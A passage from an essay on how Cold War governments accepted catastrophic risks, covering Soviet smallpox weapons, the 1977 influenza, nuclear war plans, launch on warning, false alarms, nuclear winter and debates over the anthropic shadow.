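Smallpox killed around three in ten people who caught it, and some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating it worldwide, and then donated huge quantities of vaccine to the campaign. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Ken Alibek, a senior manager in the Soviet weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said the military went on producing smallpox as a weapon. He said Soviet leaders saw eradication as a military opportunity, because countries would stop vaccinating their citizens. Parts of his account remain unconfirmed, because other countries have never been able to inspect the military sites where he said much of this work took place.

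In 1971, before its eradication, smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea in what is now Kazakhstan. Ten people fell ill, and the three who had not been vaccinated died. The authorities sealed off the city and vaccinated nearly 50,000 people within weeks. They did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization.

The first patient was a young scientist on a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniya Island, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons. In 2001 Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general and former deputy health minister, said that a smallpox test on the island had infected her. Alan Zelicoff, a physician at Sandia National Laboratories, reached the same conclusion the next year from a Soviet medical report and interviews with survivors. But the Soviet investigators had written that she caught the disease during a visit to a port. Smallpox was still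 circulating in Afghanistan, so she could have caught it naturally. She told Zelicoff that she had never left the ship, but she was recalling events from thirty years earlier. No test records have emerged to support Burgasov, so the weapons explanation is plausible but unproven.

If Burgasov was right, the accident shows how such a weapon could escape and why an escape did not have to become a global catastrophe. Smallpox had a good vaccine, most Soviet citizens had received it, and doctors knew how to contain an outbreak by vaccinating the people around it. These defences weakened after eradication, and by the late 1980s a generation was growing up without immunity, so an escape could have spread further than the one in 1971. Even then, governments could have resumed vaccination, and the outbreak might have killed millions without ending organized society. A wartime attack on many cities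 at once would have been much harder to stop.

Alibek said the military intended smallpox for distant targets such as American cities. Distance would have given Soviet citizens some protection, but not much once infected people began to travel. Soviet planners chose smallpox partly because it was contagious, so they already knew it could spread beyond its target, whereas Bravo's planners discovered only later that fallout could.

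### The influenza of 1977

The 1977 influenza pandemic may have begun with an accident in work that had no military purpose. The strain appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people under about 26, because older people had been exposed to similar viruses. It was nearly identical to strains that had circulated around 1950 and disappeared in 1957. Influenza viruses normally change a great deal in two decades, so researchers suspected that this one had been kept frozen.

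One explanation is that the virus escaped from a laboratory. The World Health Organization discounted this in 1978, after laboratories in the region denied having worked with the virus. Another explanation is that researchers gave people a live virus in a vaccine trial and failed to stop it spreading. The virologist Peter Palese reported in 2004 that a leading Chinese colleague had told him of trials involving several thousand military recruits. Some scientists suggested that the virus had survived naturally, perhaps in ice. A few people have suspected a biological weapon, but such a mild influenza would have been a poor weapon.

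Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall reviewed the evidence in 2015. They concluded that the strain was so similar to older strains that it was unlikely to have arisen naturally, but that nobody could settle its origin without new evidence. They considered a vaccine trial a very plausible alternative to a laboratory accident.

A common estimate puts the worldwide death toll at about 700,000, far more than a regional harm but far short of a global catastrophe. If researchers did start the pandemic, they almost certainly did not recognize the risk, and rivalry between the superpowers had little to do with it. The episode therefore provides almost no evidence about risk tolerance. It does suggest that a mistake at one site can harm people in nearly every country, which weakens the critics' distinction between local accidents and worldwide dangers for anything that copies itself.

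### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

The Apollo 12 astronauts splashed down on 24 November 1969 and went into quarantine. The next day President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might produce global epidemics. In 1972 the two superpowers and many other countries signed the treaty banning biological weapons.

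Nixon's government had practical reasons too. A review that year had found that biological weapons were slow and unreliable on the battlefield, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying that if anyone used germs against the country, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy, so a ban would protect the American advantage. Public anger over chemical weapons had grown since March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah. Meselson had also been arguing against biological weapons to Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger.

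This was a real sacrifice, and the United States made it without waiting for a treaty, but the military lost little that it valued. Nixon kept the nuclear arsenal, which could also cause a global catastrophe. The case shows that a government in an arms race can give up an uncontrollable weapon when it has another that serves the same purpose.

Nixon's announcement that the United States would give up biological weapons did not persuade the Soviet government to do the same. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe it and assumed that the Americans were continuing in secret. If Alibek's account is right, the Soviet programme grew partly because its managers overestimated their rival, the kind of error that Trager describes in technology races.

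### The five questions for Apollo and smallpox

| Question | Apollo 11 | Soviet smallpox weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom could the worst outcome have harmed? | Everyone, if dangerous lunar microbes existed | People in many countries, and more of them after vaccination ended |
| What did the deciders know? | Life on the Moon was unlikely, but the quarantine would probably not contain it | The disease was contagious and often fatal |
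| What probability or limit did they state? | One in a hundred million, then one in a billion; no agreed limit | None known |
| Whom did they tell? | Congress and the public heard about the danger but not how weak the quarantine was | Nobody outside a secret programme |
| What did they give up for safety? | Money and some convenience, but not the launch date | Very little; they continued after signing a ban |

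Apollo 11 is an exception to the claim that Cold War risks were only local or regional. Officials knew of a possible worldwide disaster, discussed it for years and went ahead with a quarantine that many of them doubted. But accepting odds of one in a hundred million shows only that they would tolerate at least that much risk. They might have cancelled the flight at one in a thousand. The danger from Soviet smallpox was much larger, because the virus was known to be deadly and the military prepared to use it. But without any record of the odds Soviet leaders had in mind, we can't quantify their risk tolerance either.

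## Nuclear alert and war plans: a risk of world war run for decades

Historians know much more about how governments handled the risk of nuclear war than about Soviet decisions on smallpox. Declassified papers include instructions to commanders, estimates of deaths, and warnings from officials that a war might start by mistake. These papers are the strongest evidence against the claim that Cold War governments accepted only local and regional risks.

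### What presidents heard about the dead

In 1960 American planners combined the nuclear forces of all the services into one plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. It called for a massive strike on military and urban targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies (Burr 2004, *The Creation of SIOP-62*). China's cities would be hit even if China had no part in the war.

In the spring of 1961, the White House asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how many people the nuclear war plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. Daniel Ellsberg, then a consultant on nuclear planning, had drafted the question and expected them to have no answer. But Ellsberg (2009), in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, recalls that they promptly sent a graph that began at 275 million deaths and rose to 325 million after six months. When he asked about the rest of the world, the total came to roughly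 600 million. Fallout from strikes on the submarine pens at Leningrad would have wiped out neutral Finland.

Historians have not found the document Ellsberg saw. Burr (2023), of the National Security Archive, gives a lower figure of 212 million deaths from a report the Joint Chiefs wrote that June about a possible war over Berlin. Burr compares this figure with the 600 million, but Ellsberg's 325 million is a closer match because the 212 million covers only Soviet and Chinese deaths.

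| Estimate | What it covers | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council subcommittee, 1958 | Americans killed by an imagined Soviet attack in 1961 | 50 million |
| The same study | People in the Communist bloc killed within 30 days by American retaliation | 196 million |
| Joint Chiefs, June 1961 | Soviet Union, if only the American forces on alert attacked | About 80 million |
| The same report | Soviet Union and China, if all American forces attacked | 212 million |
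| Joint Chiefs, 1961, as Ellsberg recalls | Soviet Union and China after six months | 325 million |
| The same | All countries, from American weapons alone | About 600 million |

Even the highest figure was probably too low. Ellsberg writes that planners left out deaths from fire because they found fire harder to predict than blast or fallout, and that including them would have doubled the total. He made this estimate decades later, but the National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) also concludes that official figures were regularly too low.

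About 3.1 billion people were alive in 1961, so 600 million was about a fifth of humanity and 212 million about 7 per cent. Neither figure includes Americans killed by Soviet retaliation. Whichever is right, American leaders knew that the plan would destroy societies across much of the northern hemisphere. After one briefing on the likely death toll, Kennedy said, "And we call ourselves the human race", according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was appalled by the plan, but the National Security Archive (2007) notes that the first revision under him was still massively destructive.

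### Authority to fire without the president

A Soviet strike on Washington might have killed the president before he could order retaliation, so Eisenhower gave senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), they could use this authority to respond to a nuclear attack on the United States, or to a major assault on large American forces abroad, if they had no time or no means to reach the president. They had to stop relying on it as soon as they could reach him. The assault abroad did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons.

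This made it harder for an attacker to prevent retaliation by killing one man or cutting a cable. But if communications failed during a crisis, the decision could fall to an officer who knew little about events elsewhere. Eisenhower understood this danger and tightened the drafts so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and said that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

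According to Ellsberg, that had already happened in the Pacific. He visited command posts there in 1959 and 1960 and learned that Admiral Harry Felt, the commander in Hawaii, had passed similar authority down to his subordinates. Hawaii's communications with Washington and with the western Pacific each failed about once a day. Ellsberg reported this to Kennedy's national security adviser in January 1961. Kennedy kept the policy of advance authority, according to UMass Amherst. Censored documents described in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* suggest that Lyndon Johnson did too.

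### Forces on high alert

Like airborne alert, keeping missiles and bombers ready to leave within minutes protected them from a surprise attack. At Kadena air base on Okinawa, Ellsberg's group chose when to hold a drill and watched pilots race to ten fighter-bombers, which could carry hydrogen bombs and take off within ten minutes. In the autumn of 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told Kennedy that the first twenty Minuteman missiles would be able to launch within thirty seconds once they were on normal alert.

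The Air Force was installing these missiles in Montana at the height of the Cuban missile crisis. Zuckert also assured Kennedy that, for the time being, special safety arrangements meant they would take hours to launch, but according to the National Security Archive (2019), they could have been launched immediately. Kennedy had accepted the risks of high alert in general, but he did not know about this one.

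High alert left less time to check whether an attack was real, and each side could see some of the other's preparations. In November 1983, during NATO's Able Archer exercise, crews loaded dummy warheads onto aircraft. Soviet commanders could not tell that the warheads were fake and readied aircraft with real ones, according to the Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. An American intelligence officer, Leonard Perroots, advised against responding in kind, and his commander agreed. The Claremont Review of Books quotes a later official report that called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If the Americans had matched the Soviet preparations, as the logic of high alert suggested, both sides would have had armed aircraft waiting for the other to move.

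### Launch on warning

A country that launches on warning fires its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the first enemy warhead lands. The enemy's warheads then hit empty silos, so the enemy has less to gain from attacking. Harold Brown, a former Air Force secretary, argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would make a Soviet attack on American missiles "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. However, nobody can recall a missile in flight, so a country that launched on a false warning would start a nuclear war.

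The National Security Archive's documents show that officials knew about this danger from the beginning. Around 1960 a government planning board called it "essential" to avoid launching missiles on a false warning. In 1969 a White House analyst reported that half the initial alerts from one type of radar were false, though a new satellite might give only one false alarm a year. McNamara reportedly told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles instead. Paul Nitze, a hawkish veteran of several administrations, thought launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis.

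The US armed forces prepared to launch on warning, which meant firing their missiles before incoming Soviet warheads landed. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, recalled practising this a hundred times. When Harold Brown became defence secretary in the late 1970s, he supported including a version of it in the war plan. In the autumn of 1979 William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, urged the government to cancel the option. He wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would be aimed at Soviet silos that were already empty. The government kept it. Ronald Reagan later signed a directive stating that the United States would not irrevocably rely on launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure what it would do.

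Much less is known about Soviet policy. The National Security Archive calls Soviet nuclear strategy "largely undocumented", but Blair argued that launch on warning became central to it once Soviet warning systems improved.

### Kennedy's odds and the submarine B-59

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. Almost all of President Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes, according to the Brookings Institution. Kennedy chose a naval blockade and private negotiations instead. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and offered to remove American missiles from Turkey.

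Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser and speechwriter, recalled in his biography *Kennedy* (1965) that after the Cuban missile crisis the president put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Kennedy had no way to calculate this figure, and he did not say what share of such wars would have become all-out nuclear ones. If only one in a hundred had, the chance of an all-out nuclear war at the lower end of his range would still have been one in 300, about a thousand times Arthur Compton's reported limit for the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Kennedy's risk was less severe in one respect, because a nuclear war, unlike a burning atmosphere, would probably have left survivors.

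The odds reflect the risk Kennedy thought he was taking, but they don't mean he was indifferent to it. He rejected the option most of his advisers preferred, and he gave up missiles in Turkey to get a settlement. But he had also decided that he could not leave the Soviet missiles in Cuba, even though the United States was already within range of missiles based in the Soviet Union.

Kennedy did not know everything that could go wrong. On 27 October, American destroyers near Cuba were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface by dropping small explosive charges as signals. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) quotes Vadim Orlov, who ran radio interception on board. Orlov remembered the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his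 anger, consulted two fellow officers, including Vasili Arkhipov, and decided to surface.

In the popular version, Arkhipov saved the world by refusing to let Savitsky fire. Orlov's account does not go that far, and the National Security Archive calls the part about the torpedo "controversial". In his own report, Arkhipov played down the danger and avoided the word "nuclear" except in reference to a newspaper headline. He was more worried about what happened after the submarine surfaced. American aircraft shone searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge, and he thought Savitsky might have dived by instinct, convinced that he was under attack.

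Peace News compares Orlov's account with those of two other Soviet officers and finds that all three remembered Savitsky ordering the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. John Peterson, an American officer who took part in the hunt, acknowledged in 2002 that the signalling charges might have sounded very different to the men in the submarine. Savitsky therefore probably gave the order to prepare the torpedo, but it is much less certain that he came close to firing it. Even if he had sunk a destroyer, Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

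### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to track the missiles themselves, so a fault in one should not have caused a false alarm in the other. A 1970s study by an aerospace company called the chance of matching false alarms from two different systems "infinitesimal". But the two most serious failures happened in the computers and communications equipment that handled the sensors' data.

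On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into the live system at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), and commanders saw what looked like a mass raid. American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the emergency command aircraft took off, according to Kimball (2019).

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), traces the false alerts of the following June to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip began to replace some of the zeros with the digit 2. At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, displays at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Within minutes, officers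 at every command post concluded that the data were false, because the numbers followed no sensible pattern and the sensors themselves showed nothing. NORAD reproduced the fault three days later while trying to find it, and some crews started their engines again.

One of these alarms probably led to the well-known telephone call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning with a report that Soviet missiles were on their way. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) dates the call to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date looks more likely because the alarm that night began about half an hour before the reported time of the call, and the 2,200 missiles in Kimball's account are the kind of number the faulty chip would have produced.

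Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war. Officers had a set procedure for judging warnings, and they held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four incidents reached the next stage, which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. None reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

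This is good evidence that the checks worked, but some of the safeguards were surprisingly weak. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what its own equipment was sending to other command posts. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack, without first checking it against sensor data. Odom also had his own false alarm, an early-morning call about a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*.

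The defence secretary warned Carter to expect more false alerts but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Carter therefore knew that the system made mistakes and that its safety depended on people catching them in time, and he kept it running.

### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported one American missile, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and judged the alarm false. Ground radar later detected no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had probably set off the satellite sensors meant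 to detect rocket engines.

Historians generally accept this much, but they disagree about what would have happened if Petrov had reported a real attack. Blair thought Soviet leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig doubts that they would have fired on a satellite warning alone. Soviet policy is poorly documented, so the question is hard to settle. For Blair to be right, the leaders would have had to act before radar could confirm the attack, and they had the same reason as Petrov to find a five-missile attack odd. But they were also much more afraid of a surprise attack than usual. A Czech intelligence officer said that his Soviet counterparts were obsessed with the parallel between 1983 and 1941, when Germany invaded without warning.

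### A worse war than anyone had planned for

Until the early 1980s, leaders did not know that a nuclear war might also cause a worldwide famine. Presidents had seen estimates of deaths from blast and fallout, mostly in the countries at war and their neighbours, but the risk to everyone else was largely unrecognized. In 1983, scientists including Carl Sagan argued that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth, an effect they called nuclear winter.

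Burr cites a recent estimate of five billion deaths. It comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, in which Lili Xia and colleagues modelled the effects of nuclear war on crops, livestock and fisheries. In their US-Russia war scenario, most of the deaths come from famine in countries that no bomb has hit. They assume that the fires send very large amounts of smoke into the stratosphere and that international food trade stops.

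Critics question the amount of smoke. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated a city fire in 2018 and found that a war between India and Pakistan would not send enough soot high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory replied that the simulated city contained too little to burn. A war between the United States and Russia would burn far more cities, so the Los Alamos result does not rule out a nuclear winter after such a war. Deaths would also depend on how well governments shared and replaced food, which no climate model can predict.

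Even under Xia and colleagues' estimate, more than a billion people would survive. Australia and New Zealand would do better than most countries because they grow a lot of food and would cool less. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimates about a one in a thousand chance that nuclear war will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse in the next century. But Ellsberg told Hertsgaard, in *The Secret Daniel Ellsberg Really Worries About*, that American war plans threatened virtually all life on Earth. The evidence that some people would survive is stronger, so an all-out nuclear war would be a global catastrophe but probably wouldn't cause extinction.

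### Choosing between risks

Defenders of these policies reply that leaders faced an enemy with nuclear weapons and were trying to prevent a war, not gambling with civilization for gain. If American forces had been vulnerable, Soviet leaders might have been tempted to strike first, and the United States might have felt pressure to use its weapons before losing them. Keeping forces on alert made accidents more likely but a deliberate attack less likely.

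Suppose, using invented numbers, that vulnerable forces face a 2 per cent chance of attack each year. High alert cuts this to 0.2 per cent but adds a 0.5 per cent chance of accidental war, so the total risk falls to 0.7 per cent. A leader who orders the alert makes the world safer while knowingly accepting a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe every year. It doesn't follow that this leader would accept the same risk for prestige or profit.

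Leaders also gave up some advantages for safety. In 1962 McNamara rejected an Air Force proposal for forces that could win by striking first. He told Kennedy that a hundred Soviet missiles might survive such a strike and kill about 50 million Americans. The next year, after hearing further estimates, Kennedy said a pre-emptive attack was "not possible for us".

This reply is strongest for measures that only helped nuclear forces survive an attack, such as putting missiles in submarines. But much of American policy was also meant to deter a conventional war, and the United States threatened to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe with ordinary forces. According to Ellsberg, the Joint Chiefs thought a general war was most likely to begin with an American first strike after fighting had broken out, perhaps over Berlin, and least likely to begin with a Soviet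 surprise attack. Ellsberg also says Eisenhower refused to have any plan for fighting the Soviet Union other than general war, largely to save money. Deterring a conventional war in Europe was a serious aim, since one might have killed tens of millions and turned nuclear anyway. Even so, American leaders were accepting some risk of a global catastrophe to prevent a regional one at lower cost.

Advance authority is harder to defend as a deterrent because Eisenhower kept it secret. *Safety Not Guaranteed* infers from the secrecy that he wanted only to improve the chances of winning a war, since a threat cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. That inference goes too far, because the government had another reason for secrecy. Eisenhower's secretary of state feared that allies would restrict the use of nuclear weapons or expel American forces if they found out. Soviet planners may also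 have guessed that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. But in that case the secret instructions added little deterrence, while the danger of a mistaken launch was real.

Launch on warning went further beyond what deterrence required. By the 1970s American submarines could retaliate against Soviet cities whatever happened to the silos, and Nitze listed moving all the missiles to sea as an alternative. Launching on warning allowed the United States to use its land-based missiles before they were destroyed. These were more accurate and could quickly destroy Soviet bases and command posts. Supporters could also argue that the policy discouraged an attack on the silos. But Brown and a 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, found that merely being able to launch on warning had deterrent value, because the enemy only had to fear that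 the missiles might be gone. Training crews to do it and writing it into the war plan added risk for a smaller benefit.

Some features of the first war plan are hard to connect with deterrence. The United States would also have killed some 100 million people in China, even if China had stayed out of the war, which gave Soviet leaders little additional reason to fear one. This made the worst outcome much worse, though it did not make war more likely. The planners included China because they insisted on a single list of targets.

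The high alert also outlasted the Soviet Union and the conflict that had justified it. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush said that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch", and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Both left the policy in place, although scientists had been warning about nuclear winter for two decades or more. The National Security Archive suggests that the two presidents may have wanted to avoid a fight with the Pentagon.

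## How survival distorts the record of near misses

None of the Cold War's crises or false alarms ended in a nuclear war. Some people conclude that the danger was never very great, and others that the world was lucky. It is hard to tell from the record who is right, because several kinds of case are missing from it. A disaster that killed everyone would leave no historians to record it. Governments hide many near misses. And people who look for precedents remember leaders who took a gamble more readily than those who turned one down.

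Extinction and secrecy remove evidence of danger, so the past may look safer than it was. But when the gambles that were refused are forgotten, the people in charge look more reckless than they were. Extinction distorts the record only for the few risks that could have killed everyone, whereas secrecy and selective memory affect everything from bomber crashes to world war.

### Near misses that governments hid

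In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett counts twelve well-documented episodes after 1945 in which leaders seriously considered using nuclear weapons. He includes an episode only if a senior leader took a concrete step, such as arguing for their use in a high-level meeting, ordering a study of the options during a crisis or putting nuclear forces on higher alert. He also counts thirteen close calls involving accidents or unauthorized use, a category that includes false alarms that reached senior leaders.

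American officials took part in eleven of the twelve episodes. The exception came in 1969, when a Soviet intelligence officer sounded out the United States about a possible attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The United States had more nuclear weapons than any other country throughout this period, so its leaders may really have considered using them more often than other leaders did. But they also left more papers that historians can read, so a ranking of countries by known near misses would partly reflect how much of the record is available.

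Bennett points out that governments have very strong reasons to hide close calls and everything connected with them, including how their warning and launch procedures work. Some close calls may be unknown even to the crews involved. He therefore treats the public list as a minimum. Some of the accounts may still be exaggerated, and Chatham House (2022) notes that experts disagree about what counts as a near miss and whether certain incidents were close calls at all. The dispute over the submarine B-59 is an example.

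Bennett adds that later studies of the Cuban missile crisis and the Able Archer exercise revealed much higher risks than top leaders understood at the time. These findings make the Cold War look more dangerous, but they don't suggest that its leaders were more willing to accept danger, because the leaders hadn't recognized how high the risks were.

### Gambles that people turned down

A leader who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk has a risk tolerance of at least one in a thousand, while one who refuses it as too dangerous has a lower tolerance. A collection of accepted gambles can therefore show only the minimum risk that leaders would tolerate. For example, NASA's decision to fly Apollo 11 shows only a minimum for its tolerance of the risk from lunar germs. Only a flight cancelled because of that risk could have shown an upper limit.

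Risks that people declined to take are easy to overlook because nothing happens. In 1954 Edward Teller proposed a 10,000-megaton bomb, with 200 times the yield of the largest ever exploded, and nobody built it. The United States spent seven years on Project Pluto, a cruise missile powered by an unshielded nuclear reactor that would have irradiated the land beneath its path. Engineers ran the engine on the ground, but the government cancelled the missile in 1964 before it flew.

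Suppose officials considered twenty dangerous projects and approved five. A historian who had heard only of those five would think officials approved every project, when they approved one in four.

But many refusals had little to do with danger. Ballistic missiles could do Pluto's job faster, and no target needed a bomb as large as Teller's. President Nixon gave up biological weapons when the United States already had nuclear ones. Rejecting a weapon because it isn't needed doesn't show how much danger anyone would tolerate. The biologists' halt to genetic experiments in 1974 is better evidence because they feared the consequences, but without an estimate of the danger, we can't tell how much they would have accepted.

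Bennett suggests looking for "negative cases" of nuclear crises, situations much like those in which leaders considered using nuclear weapons but in which, as far as anyone knows, leaders did not consider it. His candidates include Britain's war over the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Iraq's missile attacks on Israel in 1991. Comparing them with the twelve known episodes could show what makes leaders consider using nuclear weapons. Secrecy is a problem here too, because the British and Israeli governments may have discussed the option in private. An equivalent study of technologies would list every dangerous project that a government seriously considered in a given period, then find out what became of each and why.

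### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) worked out mathematically how extinction might hide evidence. They argue that people will underestimate the danger of a disaster that could have prevented them from existing if they judge it by how often it has happened. They call the part of history that nobody could observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Let P be the probability that a disaster strikes in a given period, and Q the probability that humanity survives if it does. There are three possible outcomes:

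- No disaster, with probability 1 − P.
- A disaster that humanity survives, with probability P × Q.
- A disaster that ends humanity, with probability P × (1 − Q).

Nobody looks back on the extinction. Among the histories that still contain observers, the share with a disaster in the past is therefore

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

One example is a huge volcanic eruption that has an even chance of happening in any million years and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Of 1,000 planets facing this risk, 500 would have no eruption in a million years, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 50 per cent, 5.5 times as high.

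The gap grows as disasters become deadlier. If nobody can survive an eruption, every observer finds a record with no eruptions, however common they are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history when an event would certainly kill everyone.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) explains that an enormous disaster could happen tomorrow, but we could not find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented us from being here to look. For the same reason, the 2010 paper says, geologists could never discover that an object 100 kilometres across had hit the Earth in the last million years.

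The argument covers fewer risks than its popular versions suggest. It applies to hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors, that remain quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Asteroids and giant volcanoes qualify. Ćirković and colleagues focus on natural hazards and say that deep history generally reveals little about human-made dangers. Other people extended the argument to the Cold War.

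### Why survival is still evidence

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but rejects the conclusion. The formula gives what survivors will see when the danger is known, but survivors know what they have seen and need to estimate the danger. They should also take into account their own survival, which is much more likely if disasters are rare.

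In an invented example, the people of a planet have survived eleven periods of a million years, with one eruption in that time. They know that they have a 10 per cent chance of surviving any eruption. They want to compare two possible eruption rates, a 1-in-2 chance per period and a 1-in-11 chance per period.

| Evidence | Its probability at the 1-in-2 rate | Its probability at the 1-in-11 rate | What it favours |
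|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | The lower rate, by 280 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 10% | The higher rate, by 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | The lower rate, by 72 to 1 |

The second row contains the anthropic shadow effect. Someone who looked only at that row would think eruptions were more common than the record suggests, but the first row outweighs it. Ignoring extinction and asking only which rate better explains one eruption in eleven periods also gives 72 to 1, because the chance of surviving that eruption is 10 per cent at either rate and so doesn't affect the comparison. Thomas shows that the two effects always cancel, so with a long enough record the observed frequency is a good guide to the true one.

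Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have observed an eruption that ended life here, so survival does not distort her evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth at the same time, knows the same history of eruptions. Thomas sees no reason for them to reach different conclusions, since they differ only in that one can say "I am Jack" and the other "I am Jill".

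This limits what we can infer from ordinary survivorship bias. Suppose a researcher picks ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has died of a heart attack, but that isn't evidence for the diet, because anyone who had died young would not have been picked. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100 on the diet, that would be strong evidence for it. Thomas thinks the Earth's history can be informative in the same way as the random sample, because nobody searched many planets for one that had survived.

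Thomas's argument also bears on the correction that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made to the safety case for Brookhaven's particle collider. They worried that the Earth's long survival proved little, so they used the date of its formation to estimate how often an event in space might sterilize whole regions of the universe. They found, with 95 per cent confidence, that such events happen at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas calculates that the Earth's survival, taken at face value, supports an interval of at least 4.5 billion years. If he is right, the correction was unnecessary and made the danger look greater than the evidence supports.

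*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023), an essay on the website LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the Cold War. It supposes that a cold war has either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction, and that the two are equally likely at the start. The chance of survival is then 1 per cent in the dangerous case and 90 per cent in the safer one. For people who find themselves alive afterwards, the probability that they lived through the dangerous case is

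0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1 per cent

The essay checks this against two rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if someone had picked a possible world and then picked them at random from its inhabitants. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to worlds with more inhabitants. The two often disagree, but here both give 1.1 per cent because the worlds that could still be ours all have the same population.

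The fall from 50 per cent to 1.1 per cent is so large only because the dangerous case is almost always fatal. If the chances of survival had been 75 per cent in the dangerous case and 99 per cent in the safe one, the probability of the dangerous case would have fallen only from 50 to 43 per cent. When a risk is tiny, survival is practically no evidence of its size. The world would almost certainly have survived the Trinity test whether the chance of igniting the atmosphere was zero or Arthur Compton's three in a million, so its survival cannot help anyone choose between those figures.

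### What is left of the shadow

*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Russian roulette to argue that survival is evidence about risk. The example answers a reply still open to defenders of the shadow, that our existence should never surprise us because we could not have observed our own absence. You pick at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and live. If survival taught you nothing, you would have no reason to prefer your gun for a second round. But people who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive about once in 1,000, because they have to survive the dangerous gun in one of the rounds. A commenter who had argued for excluding worlds without observers from the calculation later withdrew the argument.

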